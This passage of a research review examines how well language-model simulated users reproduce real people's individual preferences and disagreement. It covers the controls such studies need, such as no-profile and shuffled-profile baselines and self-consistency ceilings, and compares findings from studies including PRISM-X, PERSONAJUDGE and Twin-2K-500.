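Accuracy about individuals and fit to the overall distribution of answers can also move in opposite directions. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both as they gave models more of each survey respondent's profile. In 26 percent of the steps, one improved while the other worsened. For example, one model predicted individuals' views of immigration more accurately when it received a quarter of the available attributes instead of an eighth. But the share of respondents it predicted would answer "quite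 good" rose from 35 to 44 percent, when only 31 percent had given that answer, and the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions rose from 0.20 to 0.22.

Researchers who study disagreement among human raters often score predictions of the distribution of ratings separately from predictions of what each rater said. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with a task for each. In one example, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, and the average, 1.25, describes none of their answers. For scales like this, the competition uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a prediction has to move to match the real ratings, so predicting 4 when the real rating is 5 counts as a smaller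 error than predicting −3.

Individual predictions can be added up to give a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this and got competitive results on the distribution task. But individual answers can't be recovered from a distribution without knowing who gave which answer. Adding up imperfect predictions can also distort the population's distribution, as when the profile-reading judge turns 70 percent into 85.

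Simulated users might also disagree as often as real users on average, but about different questions. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) measures disagreement on an item as the share of votes that differ from the majority, so votes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 give 0.4. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) then correlates predicted with real disagreement across items. This is a stricter test than comparing averages, but it doesn't show whether the right people are on each side.

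A model can give the same preference distribution every time and still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the probability that a described traveler would pick each of 300 airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilized over repeated queries. But the choices differed between models, even between different sizes in the same model family, so at most one set could match the choices of real travelers.

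### Baselines without a profile

The simplest control is to run the test again with no profile. If accuracy doesn't fall, the score came from the generator's default preference. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), 87.2 percent of the preference labels generated for a PRISM experiment were the same with either of two kinds of profile. A run with no profile would show how many of those labels the generator produces by default.

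A simulator can beat the no-profile baseline without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B, and the simulator always answers B when it has no profile. If adding a profile, whatever its contents, makes it switch to A, its accuracy rises from 30 to 70 percent, even though it still predicts the same answer for everyone. A convincing study therefore also needs a baseline that predicts each person will choose what most others chose. Ahn and colleagues leave out the person's own answer when they calculate the average, since including it would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

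Park and colleagues also use the no-profile simulation to test whether a simulated person's answers are closer to that simulation's or to the real person's. With only demographics, their simulations matched the no-profile answer 75 percent of the time and the real person's answer 61 percent. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the no-profile answer 64 percent of the time and the real person's 73 percent. The richer profiles evidently moved the generator away from its default and towards the individual.

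Removing the profile only at test time is an unfair way to measure how much it helps a model trained to use profiles, such as a personalized reward model, because the model never learned to work without one. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a model that sorts news articles into categories using the author's earlier articles. Hiding those articles at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but the model was only 2.3 points more accurate with them than a model trained without them.

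### Giving the generator someone else's profile

Even if a profile improves the score, any profile might have done the same. A page about a person might lead the generator to prefer plainer or shorter answers, whoever the person is. The shuffled-profile control tests for this by giving the generator another person's profile. If accuracy doesn't drop, the generator wasn't using what was specific to the person.

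*UXBench Pro* (2026) uses scrambled profiles as a control for preference judgments. An evaluator model preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5 percent of comparisons when it saw no profile, and in 54.8 percent when it saw the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57 percent of that shift, so the other 43 percent didn't depend on the profile fitting the user.

A large fall in accuracy after shuffling can overstate how much the right profile helps, because the wrong profile can be worse than none. In the news task, the model scored 79.4 percent with the author's own articles and 69.2 percent with a random author's, a gap of about 10 points. But the model trained with no articles scored 77.1 percent, so most of the gap came from the wrong articles lowering the score. Romanova and colleagues traced much of this to subject matter, since past articles on politics help with a new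 article on politics no matter who wrote them. When they used a similar author's articles instead of a random author's, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. For authors the model hadn't seen in training, this gap was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The equivalent test for preferences would replace the plumber from Toledo first with a nurse, then with another conservative plumber from Ohio. If accuracy falls with the nurse but not with the other plumber, the generator has captured only what the man shares with a group. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses similar graded swaps, from single records matched for content to whole profiles.

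*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* applies the control to reward models. It scores each user's pairs with a reward fitted to that user, one fitted to a random other user and one fitted to everybody, and defines the gain from personalization as how much better the user's own reward does than the other user's. Comparing the user's own reward with the one fitted to everybody seems safer, because the news task suggests that a stranger's reward may do worse than no personalized reward.

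A shuffling test can show that a simulator uses information about individuals even if it uses only a little. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the finished predictions for one dataset among participants 10,000 times. The correctly matched predictions did far better than every shuffled set, but they explained only 4.4 percent of the variation in how people departed from the average answer.

A more targeted version changes a single trait. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) switches a persona between high and low appetite for risk and asks the persona which sales region it would take on and which color of phone case it would use. The switch should affect the first choice but not the second. Both questions are needed because a generator that ignores the profile would also leave the phone case unchanged.

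### Scoring contested pairs

In many pairs of answers, nearly everyone prefers the same one, perhaps because the other is wrong or rude. These pairs raise every simulator's score and hide the differences between simulators. If 80 pairs out of 100 are like this and the other 20 split people evenly, a simulator that ignores profiles gets about 90 right, while one that gets 60 percent of the contested pairs right scores 92. Scoring only the contested pairs widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 10, with scores of about 50 and 60 percent.

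A filter that selects contested pairs has to keep everyone who judged them. If a researcher scored only the people in the minority, a simulator that always picked the unpopular answer would get a perfect score. The filter also has to use real votes from several people on the same pair, because a model's predictions of what divides people could miss the same differences that its simulated users miss. PRISM can't supply these votes, but the shared prompts in Community Alignment can.

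Researchers can also group results by person. *PAFO* (2026) computes a support rate for each user, which is how often other users agree with that user's preferences, and treats the 15 percent with the lowest rates as the minority. Separate scores for such users would show how badly a simulator like the profile-reading judge does on people who prefer B, which its overall accuracy hides. This can't be done with datasets that merge different people's labels by majority vote, the usual practice in preference training according to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), because the judge that always picks A would score 100 percent against the merged labels.

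### How far people agree with themselves

When people split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer each one, or everyone may be guessing because nobody cares much. Asking the same people again distinguishes these cases. The rate at which they repeat their earlier choices, called the self-consistency ceiling, is a realistic target for the simulator.

How consistent people appear depends on how researchers measure it. Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, so genuine changes of mind count as inconsistency. Kirk and colleagues compared two judgments from the same session. They converted each participant's ratings of four models into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly. The average tau was 0.57, and the favorite was the same 68.8 percent of the time. A simulator that identified people's favorites 65 percent of the time would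 therefore be close to the limit set by their own consistency, even though it would look mediocre against a standard of 100 percent.

Calling people's self-consistency a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a good simulator could exceed it. Suppose someone picks A 80 percent of the time when shown a certain pair. Two of their choices will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, but a simulator that always picks A will match their choice 80 percent of the time. The simulator does better because it leaves out the random variation in the person's own answers. Matching people's self-consistency is therefore a very good result, but the simulator may still have room to improve.

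Ahn and colleagues use repeated answers to estimate how much a simulator could predict. In a survey that people took twice, about four weeks apart, 61 percent of the variation in how they departed from the average answer was stable, and the rest was noise. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a similar method called disagreement deconvolution, which compares a model's predictions with each rater's stable opinion. Without repeated answers, a low score could mean either that the simulator is poor or that people answer inconsistently.

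### First-person and third-person agreement

All of these tests need someone to say what the right choice was. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) distinguish first-person evaluation, by the person the profile describes, from third-person evaluation, by other people who have read the profile. Third-person judgments are much easier to collect, but agreement with them shows only that the simulated user is plausible. If the simulation and the readers' judgments both rely on the assumption that plumbers dislike congestion charges, they will agree even if the real plumber supports the charges.

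Outsiders can be quite bad at judging whether a simulated user matches a real one. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the labels that human readers and language models gave the same posts. Agreement with the writers' labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers found simulated replies at least as convincing as the real person's, while people who knew the person picked the real replies most often. Only five strangers and seven acquaintances took part, but the result fits the idea that a reply can be plausible without being accurate.

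Third-person judgments are still useful for finding out why a simulator fails. Dong and colleagues had three crowd workers read each profile, took their majority guess, and scored it against the real person's answer, as they did the model's. If human readers do no better than the model, the profile may simply lack the relevant information. Dong and colleagues call this persona sparsity, giving the example that knowing someone is a doctor does little to help predict what they like to drink.

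First-person agreement can't be measured for many simulated users because their profiles are invented. Nobody can ask PERSONA's retired manager which answer she prefers, and the human raters who checked PersonaGym's labels were also judging invented people. A developer who uses invented profiles can only test the generator on real people with similar profiles, and then has to assume that it does equally well on the invented ones.

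## How often does a simulated user choose what the real person chose?

Simulated users match real people's choices more often than chance would, but much less often than people repeat their own when asked again. Early checks found higher agreement because they tested whether a model answers the way other people think a given person would. To check PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to answer ten questions in character as one of 20 invented profiles, with four people per profile. They then had GPT-4 play the same profiles and compared its answers with the majority answer of the human imitators. Cohen's kappa mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, which means agreement on 80 to 90 percent of the questions if the answers split evenly between two options.

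GPT-4 and a group of strangers evidently interpret an invented profile in similar ways, but either could be wrong about a real person. The agreement figures are also rough, because changing one answer out of ten moves a profile's agreement by 10 percentage points. PERSONA relies on GPT-4, although Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed more with the people imitating the profiles.

### Predicting what real people chose

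Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's profile and two options, and asked which one the person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 73 percent of the time on PRISM, 64 percent on OpinionQA, which records Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and 59 percent on data about how people responded to distressing news stories. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 reached 95 percent on a fourth dataset, made from Reddit posts, but there one option tends to reveal what is in the profile. If the profile mentions enjoying the outdoors and one option is "I love hiking", choosing correctly mostly takes reading comprehension.

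The PRISM result comes closest to what a developer needs, because PRISM's participants were choosing between answers from AI models. But the profiles probably contributed little to it. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with a profile that contained only the person's religion, which they had picked as one of the less informative traits. Their counts add up to 72.7 percent accuracy for GPT-4 both with religion alone and with the full profile. On OpinionQA, however, the full profile raised accuracy from 58.8 to 63.4 percent. Another model, Command R+, gained 4.8 points from the full PRISM profiles but reached only 71.9 percent, slightly below GPT-4 with religion alone.

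Dong and colleagues suspect that many PRISM pairs contain one answer that is plainly better, which is plausible because the answers came from 21 models that varied widely in ability. If 46 percent of the pairs were that easy, a judge that got those right and guessed at random on the rest would score 73 percent. The test didn't include a run without a profile, so knowing the person's religion may have helped, though it is hard to see how it would for most prompts.

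The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for a confident answer. On PRISM, GPT-4 got 108 of its 120 confident answers right, or 90 percent, compared with 70 percent of the other 871. Keeping only the confident answers would make the simulated labels more accurate but discard 88 percent of them. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, it was still confident in 92 cases and got 81 of them right, so its confidence on PRISM seems to mark the pairs where almost anyone would make the same choice. A developer who kept only those labels would have very little disagreement to learn from.

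The filter worked more as intended on OpinionQA. GPT-4 was confident in 480 of 3,015 answers when given the full profile but in only 10 when given religion alone, so its confidence there did depend on what it knew about the person. About 80 percent of the 480 answers were correct.

On 300 OpinionQA cases, GPT-4 was right 62 percent of the time, and the majority guess of three crowd workers given the same information was right 63 percent of the time. The profiles may contain too little information for higher accuracy, although a generator that didn't share the crowd workers' assumptions about people might still do better than both.

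### The same people, two years later

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared how simulated users and the people they represented judged the same AI assistants. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, each talked with four assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this four times, once each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing.

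All four assistants were versions of Meta's Llama. One was the standard model, and another had extra training on all the PRISM ratings pooled. A third had similar training that also adapted it to each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile that contained their demographics, a description of their values and the "constitution" they had written for PRISM. The constitutions were two years old by then, but when participants saw theirs again, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected what they wanted.

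Kirk and colleagues ran the simulation in two main ways. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the harder version, GPT-4o received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the four assistants and ranked those. The table compares GPT-4o's rankings with the real ones in 1,855 trials from 497 participants. The share of pairs in the right order can be calculated from tau. For example, a tau of 0.22 means that 61 percent of pairs are right and 39 percent are wrong.

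| Source of the predicted ranking | Pairs in the right order | Average tau | Favorite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 56% | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 61% | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The same ranking for everyone (estimate) | about 60% | about 0.2 | about 33% |
| The participant's own ratings | 79% | 0.57 | 68.8% |

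The study doesn't report how accurate it would be to predict the same ranking for everyone, but its results allow a rough estimate. In the final rankings, the odds of coming first, relative to the standard model, were 1.7 for the assistant adapted to each participant, 1.6 for the one trained on pooled ratings and 0.8 for the one with a description in its prompt. The adapted assistant therefore came first about 1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.8) of the time, or one time in three. A judge that always named it as the favorite would be right about as often as GPT-4o was after its own conversations. If the lower places followed similar odds, predicting the average order for everyone would give a tau of about 0.2, close to GPT-4o's better result.

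This baseline has an advantage over GPT-4o because it uses the average order, which can only be known by asking real people. But the 497 different profiles were meant to help GPT-4o predict how people differ, and it is hard to tell from these numbers whether it did. Its clearest success was naming the favorite 40 percent of the time after reading the real conversations. Those conversations include the participant's own replies, which may reveal how they felt about each assistant, so this success may not have come from the profile.

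GPT-4o matched the population as a whole much better than it matched individuals. Kirk and colleagues estimated each assistant's overall popularity from the human rankings and from the simulated ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. After its own conversations, GPT-4o put all four assistants in the same order as people did, but after reading the real conversations, it swapped the top two, which people had ranked very close together.

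Simulated users can get the average right while predicting individual choices poorly, because a slight tendency in the right direction becomes clear over 1,855 trials. The correlation also covers only four assistants, and ranking them by reply length alone would have given almost the same order as the participants' choices. The two assistants with extra training wrote first replies of about 355 characters, the standard model about 306, and the one with a description in its prompt about 262. People and GPT-4o favored longer answers to a similar degree. A developer might reasonably use such simulated users to find out which of several assistants is more popular, but they would be a poor guide to which assistant a particular person prefers.

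Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order of the conversations. When it ranked its own conversations, it chose the first assistant as best 44.9 percent of the time and the last 7.2 percent. Human participants chose the first 24.1 percent of the time and the last 28.6 percent. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, but a bias this strong must still have overridden many weak preferences that the profile might have produced.

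The simulated users also raised different and less varied topics than the real participants, which might explain why GPT-4o did worse after its own conversations. But when Kirk and colleagues started those conversations with the participant's real opening message, the results were about the same.

Kirk and colleagues call their simulator widely used but relatively naive, and say it doesn't show the limit of what better methods could achieve. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models exist now. Researchers have tried to improve on such simulators by showing the generator more of a person's past judgments, writing longer profiles, using newer generators, and training a model specifically to imitate people.

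### Learning from earlier judgments

Examples of how a person judged other answers seem to improve predictions more than descriptions of that person do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from 321 Japanese high-school students. The students answered biology questions, received feedback written by a language model, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as how easy it was to understand. Six generators, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then predicted the ratings. Without examples, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was often only about 0.1, even when the generator was given the student's personality scores and attitude to biology. Every generator improved when it was also given the student's ratings of feedback on six other questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached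 a correlation of 0.48.

That is a large gain, but some of it might not help with preference pairs. Furuhashi and colleagues calculated the correlation over all students and criteria together, so it rises if a generator learns that some students mark more generously than others. But a generous student gives both answers in a pair a high mark, so knowing that they are generous doesn't help predict which answer they would choose.

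In the same study, when GPT-5 had no information about the student, its average rating differed from the students' average by at least a point in 65 cases, and it was higher in all of them. In 29 of those cases, the feedback was of a kind written to cover everything the student might need. By default, the models apparently rated thorough feedback higher than the students did. If a developer used them to label the two mortgage explanations, the models might choose the page-long one for the same reason.

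*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a person's earlier judgments could be used to predict their judgments on new preference pairs. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing A, B or neutral. A generator was given between one and eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted how they would judge new pairs. Some prompts also included the annotator's reasons, which they had explained aloud while watching a replay of their own work.

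Examples raised average accuracy across all the versions He and colleagues tried, from 45.2 to 48.0 percent for harmlessness and from 49.6 to 51.0 percent for helpfulness. Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33 percent of the time. The version they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the reasons for them, reached 58.1 percent for harmlessness and 55.8 percent for helpfulness. Records of where the annotator clicked and how long they looked at each answer tended to lower accuracy, though these records took about a fifth as long to collect as spoken reasons.

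The study also tested the generators with another annotator's examples, which is equivalent to a shuffled-profile control. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower for harmlessness and 4.4 points lower for helpfulness, so the generators had learned something specific to the person.

The generators didn't learn very much, however. He and colleagues compared them with a rule that always predicts each annotator's most common label, and the generators were not reliably better on either task. This rule works well for annotators who often choose "neutral." The comparison is a little harsh, because a rule that always answers "neutral" would produce no preference pairs, while a simulator with the same accuracy would provide at least some information about which answers people like.

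More worryingly, the generators predicted an annotator's label in about 36 percent of the cases where the annotator disagreed with the majority. These cases made up between a fifth and a quarter of the total. He et al. point out that a judge that always followed the majority would get none of them right, but one that chose labels at random would get 33 percent. Annotators who disagreed with the others more often were also harder to simulate in general, and they are the people a developer would most want simulated users to represent.

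Real people also often have no preference. The annotators in He et al.'s study chose neutral for 44 percent of the harmlessness pairs and 31 percent of the helpfulness pairs. On helpfulness, the generators were worse at predicting the choices of annotators who chose neutral more often, with a correlation of −0.89. Dong et al. found that their generators rarely chose a tie, even when ties were allowed. A dataset that forces every simulated user to pick a winner will therefore contain many preferences that the real people wouldn't have expressed.

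### Longer profiles and newer generators

Past judgments are expensive to collect, so a long profile that works for any question would be more convenient. One large public attempt at such a profile uses people's answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that, in the first test, a generator given these answers predicted responses to further questions with 71.7 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

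In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with the same group of people. They asked about things the profiles didn't directly cover, such as whether a participant would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and added the controls that show how much the profile contributes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the prediction and the real answer, divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulator predicts 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

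| What the generator received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No profile | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| *For comparison: random answers* | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Simulated users given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than those given 14 demographic facts, and barely more accurate than those given nothing. The long profiles did better on correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 means the simulated answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

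This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' earlier result, in which interviews raised agreement on survey questions from 60 to 69 percent. The results probably differ because the interviews often touched on the survey's subjects, while Peng and colleagues deliberately chose new ones. A developer who wants to know which mortgage explanation someone prefers should probably ask how they like things explained, and could skip most questions about their life.

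The evidence on newer generators is mixed. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the recent model that Park and colleagues used, did well only when given more than demographics. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated design preferences and found that GPT-5.2's were no closer to people's than GPT-4.1's. The only significant difference was in how well the models reproduced the order of people's preferences, where GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher (0.48 to 0.35). Detailed personas didn't systematically improve the results. These findings fit the idea that missing information is a bigger problem than weak generators, although a stronger generator may still make better use of good information. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, benefited a lot from six examples.

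### Simulators trained to imitate people

Another option is to train the generator on real people's responses. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. With interviews and survey answers in its prompt, the model matched 69.0 percent of people's survey responses before training. Training it on other participants' profiles and responses to the same questions raised this to 75.2 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 percent without such training.

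The trained model still needed the profile, and reached only 62.2 percent when trained with demographics alone. A much simpler statistical method, which combined many small decision trees and used no language model, reached 72.6 percent from demographics and other survey answers, about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interviews and surveys. But both the trained model and the decision trees had learned from other people's answers to the questions they were predicting. To produce preference data this way, a developer would first need many real people to judge each pair of answers. The developer would then already have much of the human data that simulation was supposed to replace, and would be using the simulator to extend it to more people.

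In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a simulator for situations it hasn't seen. They argue that models trained to copy people's replies mainly learn their style, such as using a lot of emojis, and often take the opposite position to the real person. HumanLM learns to first describe the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and stance, and then write a reply that fits it. During training, another language model scores both the description and the reply against what the person actually wrote.

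To test HumanLM, Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to describe their values and how they communicate, and then to write a reply to a Reddit post about a personal problem. Each participant compared their own reply with three simulated ones, one each from HumanLM, the model it was built on, and a version with more conventional training. Participants judged HumanLM's reply closest to their own 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 and 27.9 percent for the others.

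These first-person judgments are a strength of the study, but they only compare simulators with one another. All three simulators had the same profile, so the test can't show how much the profile mattered. A sensible, sympathetic reply to someone's family quarrel may resemble what most people would write. Wu and colleagues also had a language model score simulated replies across six collections of real comments, reviews and messages. HumanLM averaged 13.2 percent, against 9.5 percent for the untrained model, which is still far from reproducing what people said. A simulator that writes replies like someone's also may not choose the answers that person would choose. HumanLM might do both well, but the study didn't test it on preference judgments.

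### What the controls allow

The controls differ enough that the scores can't be ranked against one another. The table lists the main comparisons that each study provides.

| Study | What the simulator had to match | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | Strangers imitating an invented person | Agreement between human imitators |
| Dong and colleagues | People's choices between two options | One-trait profile; human readers |
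| Kirk and colleagues | People's rankings of four assistants | Self-consistency within a session |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | Students' ratings of feedback | No profile |
| He and colleagues | Annotators' choices of A, B or neutral | No examples; another person's examples; most common label |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers in new surveys and experiments | No profile; demographics only |
| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, traits and money games | Demographics only; most common answer; retest after two weeks |
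| Wu and colleagues | People's written replies | Two other simulators |

He and colleagues have the best evidence that a simulator used information about the individual when judging AI answers, because replacing that person's examples with someone else's made it less accurate. But they didn't ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so we can't tell whether 58 percent accuracy is far below what is possible or fairly close to it. In PRISM-X, people matched their own choices much more often than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve. But the main results don't include a run with no profile or with someone else's, so they can't show whether the profiles helped.

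## Do simulated users disagree as much as real people do?

Simulated users usually disagree less than real people do, at least when the generator plays one person at a time. Ahn and colleagues compared simulated and human survey answers in four datasets. In three of them, the spread of simulated answers to a typical question was only 49, 58 and 63 percent of the human spread. In the fourth, an American election survey, the two spreads were about the same.

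### When the profile is silent

A profile leaves out most of what a person likes. The Toledo plumber's profile covers his age, family, politics and motorcycles, but not whether he wants a recipe as bullet points or as paragraphs. Suppose he and 99 other simulated users compare the two versions, and none of their profiles mentions formatting. The generator still has to choose for each of them. If it picks bullet points when it has no profile, it will probably pick them for all hundred. The dataset would then record the generator's default preference as if a hundred people shared it.

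Real people have many preferences that don't follow from a general description. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more, and cilantro less, than most people do. In their data, such question-specific tastes made up about nine tenths of the stable differences between people, and the rest was a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of the question-specific part, while the simulations recovered about 10 percent.

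The simulations did much better on ten questions about which policies people supported than on 29 other questions. The question-specific differences they captured amounted to 13.4 percent of the variation between people on the policy questions but 0.4 percent on the others, even though people's tastes were nearly as stable there. The profiles probably contained more information about politics, but Ahn and colleagues point out that the generator may also have missed information that was there.

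Even a generator that uses every clue perfectly can remove all disagreement. Suppose the profiles sort 100 people into two equal groups, and 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other prefer the short mortgage answer. The short answer is the best guess for every person, so a generator that always makes the best guess is 70 percent accurate and shows no disagreement, like the earlier judge that always picked A. If it instead picks the short answer 80 percent of the time for the first group and 60 percent for the second, it reproduces the population's 70/30 split, but its accuracy falls to 60 percent. Most of the restored disagreement is random, because the profiles don't reveal who within each group prefers the long answer.

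The general rule divides the variation in people's answers (Y) into two parts, given their profiles (X):

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Real people's answers vary in two ways. The average answer differs between profiles, and people who share a profile also differ from one another. When answers are numbers on a scale, a generator that gives the average answer for each profile reproduces only the first kind of variation. Some narrowing in simulated answers is therefore reasonable when profiles leave out information. It is worse for the answers to collapse toward the generator's default preference, because most people might not share that preference.

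### How alike simulated users are

PRISM-X found that simulated users' messages vary less than real people's. Kirk and colleagues converted both groups' messages into embeddings and measured the distance between every pair of real users and every pair of simulated users in each of the four conversation domains. They compared the two sets of distances with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It was above 0.90 in every domain, so nearly all pairs of simulated users were closer together than nearly all pairs of real ones. The difference was greatest on emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied the most and the simulated ones stayed tightly clustered.

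Simulated users often wrote about subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, and rarely raised some of the most divisive ones. They also wrote in a similar, polished style. On a ten-point scale of naturalness, an automated grader gave real messages an average of 7.3 and simulated ones 2.3. These results don't show whether simulated users' preferences are also alike, because two people who write similar messages can still prefer different answers. But a developer who lets simulated users write their own prompts will collect preferences about a narrower range of subjects.

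In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three models stand in for 100 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and answer 16 of its questions on gender, politics and religion. In one version, for each of a respondent's characteristics, a model first wrote claims that someone with that characteristic might make. On half of the questions, the claims agreed with the question's premise whatever the demographics. For example, they always supported a government's right to keep people under video surveillance in public.

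This could mean that the models have a fixed view of surveillance or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked about. Reversing the wording of the questions would help show which. The models did sometimes disagree with a statement, however. One real respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, thought university was more important for a boy than for a girl. A model playing him strongly disagreed, reasoning that he valued education equally "despite past societal norms favoring boys", though nothing in his profile supported that.

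Adding more profiles doesn't solve the problem. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented profiles with 26 attributes each and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. One model, trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer 84 percent of the time. The researchers also measured coverage, the share of 2,058 real American respondents who had at least one simulated person about as similar to them as their nearest human neighbors. Coverage ranged from 6 to 80 percent. It rose only slowly as the number of profiles grew from 50 to 1,100, and stayed far below the level reached by samples of real people. The profiles weren't based on the American respondents, so a perfect match was never possible, but they were built to be more varied than a single country's population.

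### Why the answers narrow

One explanation is that profile traits predict very little. An early study, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), ran regressions on ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as politeness, toxicity and irony. The raters' recorded traits explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in their ratings. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and behavior together explained 72 percent of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. This difference may be why the election survey was the exception in Ahn and colleagues' data. Judging a chatbot's answer is presumably more like rating politeness than like voting, so profile traits probably predict little about those judgments too.

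Hu and Collier also found that profiles improved the models' predictions roughly in proportion to how informative the profiles were. On survey questions, a 70-billion-parameter model captured up to 81 percent of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Even models of that time could evidently make good use of an informative profile.

The same profiles produce very different amounts of disagreement at different stages of a model's training, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared training stages of one model family, from Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3, on 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey. Each profile was about 60 words long and covered values, trust and religion as well as demographics. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of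 the human ones, averaged over countries and questions.

| Stage of training | Spread relative to people | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After learning from example answers to instructions | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Preference-tuned model, trained further on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |
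| *For comparison: each question's most common answer* | 0 | 52.6% |

In this model family, half the spread disappeared when the model learned to follow instructions from examples, the stage before preference tuning. Researchers often blame the loss of variety on preference tuning, which rewards whatever people like on average, but here general preference tuning restored a little of the spread. Preference tuning on survey answers then narrowed it again, while making the model more accurate.

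The base model's answers varied more than people's did and were further from the real answers, on average, than those of the later Tulu stages, so some of its extra disagreement came from wrong answers. It also received its instructions as plain text rather than as a chat, which may have affected the result.

The narrowing varied greatly by country. The base model's spread was about the same for Western countries as for the others. After training on survey answers, the model kept 87 percent of the human spread for Britain and 11 percent for Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, while the real average in Kenya was 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Ziaei estimates that the best possible predictions from these profiles would keep about 31 percent of the human spread on average. The model fell below that for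 Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, which suggests that it missed differences that could have been predicted from the profiles.

In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three base models and their tuned versions gave interview-style answers to 59 questions about economics from an American opinion survey. A separate model then sorted the replies into the survey's answer categories. The tuned models' answers were further from the human distribution than the base models' answers in every comparison, with an average total variation distance of 0.37 to 0.46, against 0.25 to 0.27. An even spread across the four options gives a distance of 0.27, so the base models did little better than that by this measure, although they clearly beat it on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

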